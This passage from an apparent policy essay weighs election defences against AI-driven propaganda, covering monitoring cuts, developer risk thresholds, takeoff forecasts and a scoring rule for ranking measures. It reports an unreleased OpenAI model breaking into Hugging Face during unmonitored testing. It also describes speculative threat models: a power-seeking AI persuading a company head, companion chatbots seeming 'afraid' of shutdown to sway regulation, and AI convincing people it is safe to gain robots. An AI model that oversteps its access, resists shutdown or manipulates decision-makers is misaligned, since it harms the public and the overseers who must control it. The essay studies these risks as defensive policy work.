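| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Advises on election security | Lost about a third of its staff, reportedly including more than a dozen who monitored foreign disinformation |
| Global Engagement Center, at the State Department | Coordinated responses to foreign propaganda | Closed |

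The Brennan Center opposes these cuts. The administration says they end government interference with Americans' speech, and some of the work did involve officials contacting platforms about users' posts. That is a good argument for keeping the monitors away from domestic opinion, but a weaker one for ending the tracking of Russian military intelligence altogether.

The effects were visible by 14 October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterms, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening. An election official who saw a suspicious video that month had fewer people to call than in October 2024.

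Nobody can say how many operations went unnoticed as a result, and counting the reported ones could mislead. Suppose investigators find 30 of 50 operations in one election and, after cuts, 24 of 80 in the next. The number of operations has risen by 60%, but the public count has fallen by 20%. A threshold based on detected operations therefore has to account for how many people were looking.

AI developers and platforms still look for propaganda campaigns, which is how OpenAI discovered the seven invented Iranian journalists in October. But each group seems to be relying on others to deal with the problem. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework partly because it thought society should handle that risk. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, partly because of "the viability of social defenses". But the American government had already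 cut some of those defences by the time Google published its current framework in April 2026. The Brennan Center, in turn, takes some comfort in what technology companies could do if they chose.

Companies also fail to watch their own systems. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. Anyone who monitors only the systems they already think are dangerous will make the same mistake. This is a reason to audit randomly chosen popular chatbots for propaganda, including ones that have never drawn a complaint.

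### When passing a threshold changes nothing

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had risen to "medium" risk for persuasion by April 2025. Only the next level, "high", would have required action. OpenAI then stopped evaluating persuasion under the framework, before it had to decide whether a model that beats champion debaters should be rated "high". It also abolished the "low" and "medium" levels for every risk, explaining that they had played no part in how it ran the programme.

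OpenAI behaved very differently when a threshold had consequences. Its 2025 framework commits it to halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level. It paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which took roughly 20% extra computing power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

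The break-in at Hugging Face also put pressure on the company, so the threshold may not fully explain its response. Cyberattacks are easier to agree about than propaganda, because few people want their hospital's computers hacked, while roughly half of voters may be pleased with the result of a propaganda campaign. This makes it especially important to agree on the response to propaganda before anyone knows who will benefit. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, and a company that sets its own thresholds can change them.

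An election commission can make inaction harder by making the audit the default. Before the campaign, it could publish the 12% level, set aside money for the audit and sign a contract with the auditors. The audit would then begin automatically when two surveys in a row passed the level. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have to do so openly and explain why.

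## Choosing what to do first when the speed of progress is unknown

After the election commission sets its warning thresholds, it has to decide which defences to start building now and which to leave until AI passes a threshold. The choice depends partly on how fast AI will advance, and forecasters disagree widely about that. But some defences are worth starting now whichever forecaster is right.

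### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Four forecasts from November 2026 show the range of views. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the current view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a recent change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The slowest forecast is from Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, whom Patel interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

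| Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | A one-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence that could overthrow a government |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
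| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and even odds of full automation by 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their forecasts are about different events, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 makes their disagreement look somewhat larger than it is.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the chance of reaching that speed-up by November at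 less than 4%.

Patel was most impressed by AI's success in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because a company can test whether a new training method works and doesn't much care whether it comes with a new theory.

Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and data. If it could, ten years of progress might fit into six months, but Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *Persuasion Tools* and is now at the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such a speedup above 50%. Patel reports that both agreed society needs a plan in either case.

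The record of past forecasts doesn't settle how fast AI will progress. Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside two companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The extrapolations overstated the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. But Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

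Forecasts can also change faster than a public body can change its plans. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November, their group thought AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but a commission that rebuilt its plans around each new forecast would have changed direction in the middle of an election year.

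### Better AI and wider use

A forecast of what AI will be able to do in a laboratory doesn't show how soon AI will affect voters. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by its effects on the world. One such measure is how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year after AI automated science. Some people expect centuries of progress within months. Others think AI would first have to automate the factories that make its chips and machines, which would take years. Cotra suspects that many people who don't worry about AI expect hardly any acceleration, even if they think very capable AI is close.

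Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that a technology changes society only after people have built products with it and learned to use them. He doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he accepts that self-improving AI could break the usual pattern.

Different groups also adopt AI at different rates. The operators of DC Weekly could start using GPT-3 as soon as they had access to it, and their American readers didn't have to adopt anything. A campaign that wants to persuade people in conversation has to wait until those people are willing to talk to a chatbot, and an election office may need months to approve a new tool for its staff. Propagandists can therefore be well ahead of the officials who oppose them even if everyone has access to the same models.

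If AI improves quickly but few people use the newest models, the people most exposed will be those who get them first, such as ministers and the heads of AI companies. If AI improves slowly but use keeps growing, the main change will be that more voters ask the same few chatbots about politics. The commission can survey voters to find out how many use chatbots, but it can't measure next year's AI.

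### Does mass persuasion matter in a fast takeoff?

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, argued in 2021 that AI persuasion would matter mainly if takeoff was fairly slow. A short message from a stranger rarely changes people's behaviour, but friends and partners influence them a great deal over time. AI might gain similar influence as a companion, tutor or assistant. Barnes imagined an assistant so reliable about everyday matters that users would trust it over their friends about half the time on questions they couldn't check. They might then let it summarise the news.

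Such assistants would take years to spread and change people's beliefs. If AI that could carry out long-term plans arrived first, Barnes thought, people should worry more about it seizing power, with persuasion as only one of its methods. Barnes guessed that persuasion was about a tenth as large a threat as the standard ways alignment might fail.

Barnes also gave a reason why persuasion might come several years earlier than such planning. A developer can train a model on conversations that last minutes or hours and soon see whether people changed their minds. It is much harder to train a model on plans that take months to succeed or fail.

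One reply to Barnes is that much of the adoption has already happened. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI passed a billion users less than four years after launching ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Schwartz (2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry, who said in November that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. Fry also said that people now used it for about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. The owner of a chatbot with that many users could give them all a more persuasive model in a single update.

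That shortens the delay Barnes described, but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's first billion users included people who used its programming tools, and people who use a chatbot don't necessarily trust it over their friends. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a hidden political campaign achieved little, partly because its subject rarely came up.

The electoral calendar also supports Barnes. If a country votes every four years and a six-month takeoff could begin at any time, there is only a one-in-eight chance that a national election falls within it. For a two-year takeoff, the chance is one in two. Public opinion could still matter between elections, for example if a government was deciding whether to pause AI development. Barnes imagined companies using popular companion chatbots to turn people against a regulation by making them feel sorry for a companion that was "afraid"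 of being shut down.

A reader of Barnes's essay objected that it concentrated on exotic technology. The reader thought it would be very dangerous if AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of partisan media, even if nobody ever became attached to a chatbot. This could happen without any takeoff, so slow progress isn't necessarily safe.

In a fast takeoff, the greatest danger may be persuasion of the few people who make decisions during those months. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system seeking power could start by winning over the head of an AI company. Such people tend to be optimistic about AI and may be biased towards a system they helped create. The company's models also talk to hundreds of millions of people and write software that runs almost everywhere.

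The post also gives the opposing view, that people compete for power and society adapts when someone finds a new way to get it. A commenter adds that evolution has rewarded humans for persuading one another but not for doing advanced mathematics, so AI may surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. Patel's argument gives this some support, because it relies on AI's strength in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can quickly check whether a minister has changed her mind.

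Another commenter asked what an AI system would do with its influence if it still needed people to run the economy. One answer was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, so that they would build the robots it needed to run the economy without them.

This is speculation, and no experiment has tested AI persuasion on the heads of governments or AI companies. But the danger doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion. A minister with two days to decide about the power grid may follow her AI adviser because it has usually been right. Her colleagues might talk her out of it if they had time, but a fast takeoff would leave them very little. Barnes's argument is therefore a good reason to worry less about fake crowds and new mass campaigns in a fast takeoff, but not about advice to leaders.

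### A rule for comparing measures

A defender who doesn't know how fast takeoff will be can give each speed a probability and calculate

value of starting now = Σ [probability of each speed × (benefit if started now − benefit if started at the warning sign)] − cost.

The Σ adds up the results for slow, medium and fast takeoff, where "slow" includes the possibility that takeoff never happens. The cost is the extra cost of starting now instead of waiting. Because of the subtraction inside the brackets, a very useful measure can still score close to zero if it would work just as well when started later.

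The table applies the rule to three measures. All the figures are invented. The measures cost the same, so cost doesn't affect their order. The first three columns of numbers show how much more benefit each measure brings if the commission starts it now.

| Measure | Slow | Medium | Fast | Score with a 30% chance of fast takeoff | Score with a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance marks | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
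| Account enforcement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Verified channels for officials | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The first set of scores uses probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for slow, medium and fast takeoff, so provenance marks score 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.9. The second set uses probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which lowers the score for provenance marks to 2.3 and raises the score for verified channels to 3.6. Verified channels now rank above provenance marks, although only the probabilities have changed.

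Starting early on the marks helps most in a medium takeoff because they take so long to become useful. Suppose they take three years, and that the danger is five years away in a slow takeoff, three in a medium one and one in a fast one. Suppose also that the warning sign appears 30 months before the danger in the slow case, 12 months before it in the medium case and one month before it in the fast case. If the commission waits for the sign, the marks will be six months late in the slow case and two years late in the medium one. Starting now avoids both delays. But in the fast case, the marks will be two years late even if work starts today, and takeoff will be over by then.

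By contrast, a verified channel that the public can learn in six months will still be ready in the slow and medium cases if the commission waits for the warning sign. In the fast case it will be five months late, and those months could be most of the takeoff. The table still gives an early start 2 points in a medium takeoff because the sign might appear later than expected.

### How much the forecast matters

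With these figures, the marks come first until the chance of a fast takeoff reaches about 39%, assuming the ratio of slow to medium takeoff stays at three to four. Erdil's 20% is below that threshold and Kokotajlo's 50% is above it. They were forecasting an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is not quite the same as a fast takeoff, but a disagreement they considered fairly small could still change the commission's first choice.

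If the commission can carry out two measures, the disagreement doesn't affect its choice, because the marks and the verified channels are the top two under both sets of probabilities. Account enforcement can't rank above the channels under any forecast, because it never gains more than they do at any speed of progress.

Better forecasts would also add less benefit than a second measure. If the commission knew the speed of progress in advance, it would choose the marks for a slow or medium takeoff and the channels for a fast one. Its average benefit under the first set of probabilities would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1, compared with 2.9 from choosing the marks without knowing the speed. A perfect forecast would add 1.2, while funding the channels as well as the marks would add 2.3.

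Commissioners who don't trust any of the probabilities could instead compare how far each choice could fall short of the best one. If they choose the marks and takeoff is fast, they gain 1 when they could have gained 5, a shortfall of 4. Account enforcement could also fall short by 4, in a medium takeoff. The channels could fall short by at most 3, also in a medium takeoff, so commissioners using this more cautious method would put the channels first.

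### Where the rule misleads

The scores look more precise than they are. If the marks gained 3 points from an early start in a medium takeoff instead of 5, their first score would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, behind the channels. Nobody has measured these benefits well enough to tell 3 from 5. A commission should therefore try several plausible values and, if one option's lead disappears under some of them, treat the options as tied.

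The rule also confuses how fast takeoff is with when it begins. A fast takeoff in 2027 would come too soon for provenance marks, but they would be ready for one in 2038 if work on them started now rather than at a last-minute warning. Suppose half of the 30% chance of a fast takeoff belongs to a late one, in which the marks gain 5 instead of 1. Their score then rises from 2.9 to 3.5. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff many years from now therefore has good reason to start slow projects today.

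The measures rarely require equal resources either. A call-back rule requires almost none from an election office, while provenance marks need cooperation from the makers of cameras, software and platforms. If we deduct 2 points for the resources the marks require and 0.2 for those the channels require, the channels lead by 2.1 to 0.9 even with only a 30% chance of fast takeoff.

Measures also affect one another, so their scores can't just be added together. Marks and verified channels both help people recognise a genuine statement from the election office. If this overlap is worth 1.5 points, the pair scores 2.9 + 2.3 − 1.5 = 3.7. Marks and account enforcement score 3.9 if they don't overlap, so enforcement could be the better second choice even though it scored lowest by itself. Other measures depend on each other. A posting limit, for example, does little if an operator can open as many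 accounts as it likes. The commission should therefore score whole packages, but only the few it might really choose, since ten measures can form 1,023 combinations.

Some measures do harm, and starting them early makes the harm last longer. Investigators looking for fake farmers will sometimes close real farmers' accounts. If several extra years of such mistakes take 1 point off the value of account enforcement in a slow takeoff, its first score falls from 1.0 to 0.7. An average can also hide a rare but severe harm. For example, a government that wants the dam might use its power over accounts to silence opponents just before the referendum. The commission should reject any design that makes this easy, however well it scores.

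Finally, the rule depends on somebody acting when the warning sign appears. Suppose a measure brings a benefit of 8 if started now and 6 if started at the sign, so starting now gains 2. If there is only an even chance that anyone will act on the sign, the average benefit of waiting falls to 3, and the gain from starting now rises to 5. Defenders who have ignored their own thresholds before should therefore start more of their measures early.

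### Three groups of measures

To decide which measures to start at all, the commission has to subtract each one's cost from its score. Suppose each measure costs 1.3 points. The marks and the channels still score above zero under both sets of probabilities, so the commission should start them now. Account enforcement scores −0.3 when fast takeoff has a 30% chance and 0.2 when it has a 60% chance, so it is worth starting now only if takeoff is likely to be fast. If a measure scores below zero in both cases, the commission should wait for a warning sign before starting it, although preparing for it may still be worthwhile.

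The next table sorts real measures in the same way. Nobody has measured the figures needed to apply the rule, so the sorting relies on judgments about each measure's cost, lead time and side effects.

| When to start | Measures | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now, at any speed | Call-back rules and one verified channel for official notices | They cost little and work within days or months |
| Now, at any speed | A leader's AI adviser and the system that checks it come from different developers | Governments can change purchasing rules before an emergency |
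| Now, at any speed | Audits of popular chatbots for political bias | They are cheap, and parties may accept them more readily before they know who benefits |
| Now, at any speed | Provenance marks, beginning with genuine official footage | They take years, so a late start wastes most of their value |
| Now, only if takeoff is likely to be fast | Larger teams to investigate coordinated accounts | A slow takeoff leaves time to hire and train people after a warning sign |
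| Now, only if takeoff is likely to be fast | Full-time human experts to challenge the AI advice that leaders receive | They are expensive, and leaders may not need them for years |
| Prepare, but hold until a warning sign | Tighter posting limits | Platforms can impose them within weeks, and they burden honest users |
| Prepare, but hold until a warning sign | Limits on the speed and length of campaign chatbots' replies | They also deprive voters of information |
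| Prepare, but hold until a warning sign | Proof of personhood on large platforms | It could exclude people without identity papers |

Holding a measure back works only if preparation shortens the time needed to introduce it. For posting limits, a platform can write and test the software, decide who may switch it on, and set a date for it to switch off. Proof of personhood needs more work, because people have to agree on standards and find trusted issuers. If that work doesn't start now, a warning sign will come several years too late to be useful.

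The commission can sometimes prepare to act later instead of starting now. For example, it could pay a firm to keep investigators available rather than hire a larger team. Suppose this costs 0.2 points instead of 1.3, and gains nothing in a slow takeoff and 1 point in a medium or fast one. It scores 0.5 if the chance of a fast takeoff is 30% and 0.7 if the chance is 60%, so it beats hiring the team now in both cases. However, the firm may have promised the same investigators to several clients, who would all need them in the same week.

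Long school courses on judging evidence don't fit any of the three groups, because they are worth starting now only if takeoff is likely to be slow. An education ministry may want them anyway, but the commission shouldn't pay for them with money meant for the next referendum.

New laws are difficult for a similar reason. A law requiring campaign chatbots to tell everyone the same thing could take two to five years, which is too long in a fast takeoff. While the legislature works on the law, both sides in the dam referendum could sign a voluntary agreement with the same terms within weeks. The agreement would be easier to break, but it would give the public a commitment to hold the campaigns to in the meantime.

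If the commission can afford only one programme, it should begin with the verified channel and the call-back rules. These would be useful even without rapid AI progress, because fraudsters already imitate executives' voices. They also cost so little that the commission may have money left for an audit of the chatbot most voters use.

The commission can then review its probabilities on fixed dates, perhaps every six months. It should continue the measures that are worth starting at any speed of progress, and use new forecasts mainly to decide whether to expand its investigation team. It should hire more investigators only if two reviews in a row support it, because training them takes about a year and forecasts can change quickly. One group's forecasts moved from well behind its own scenario to ahead of it in nine months.
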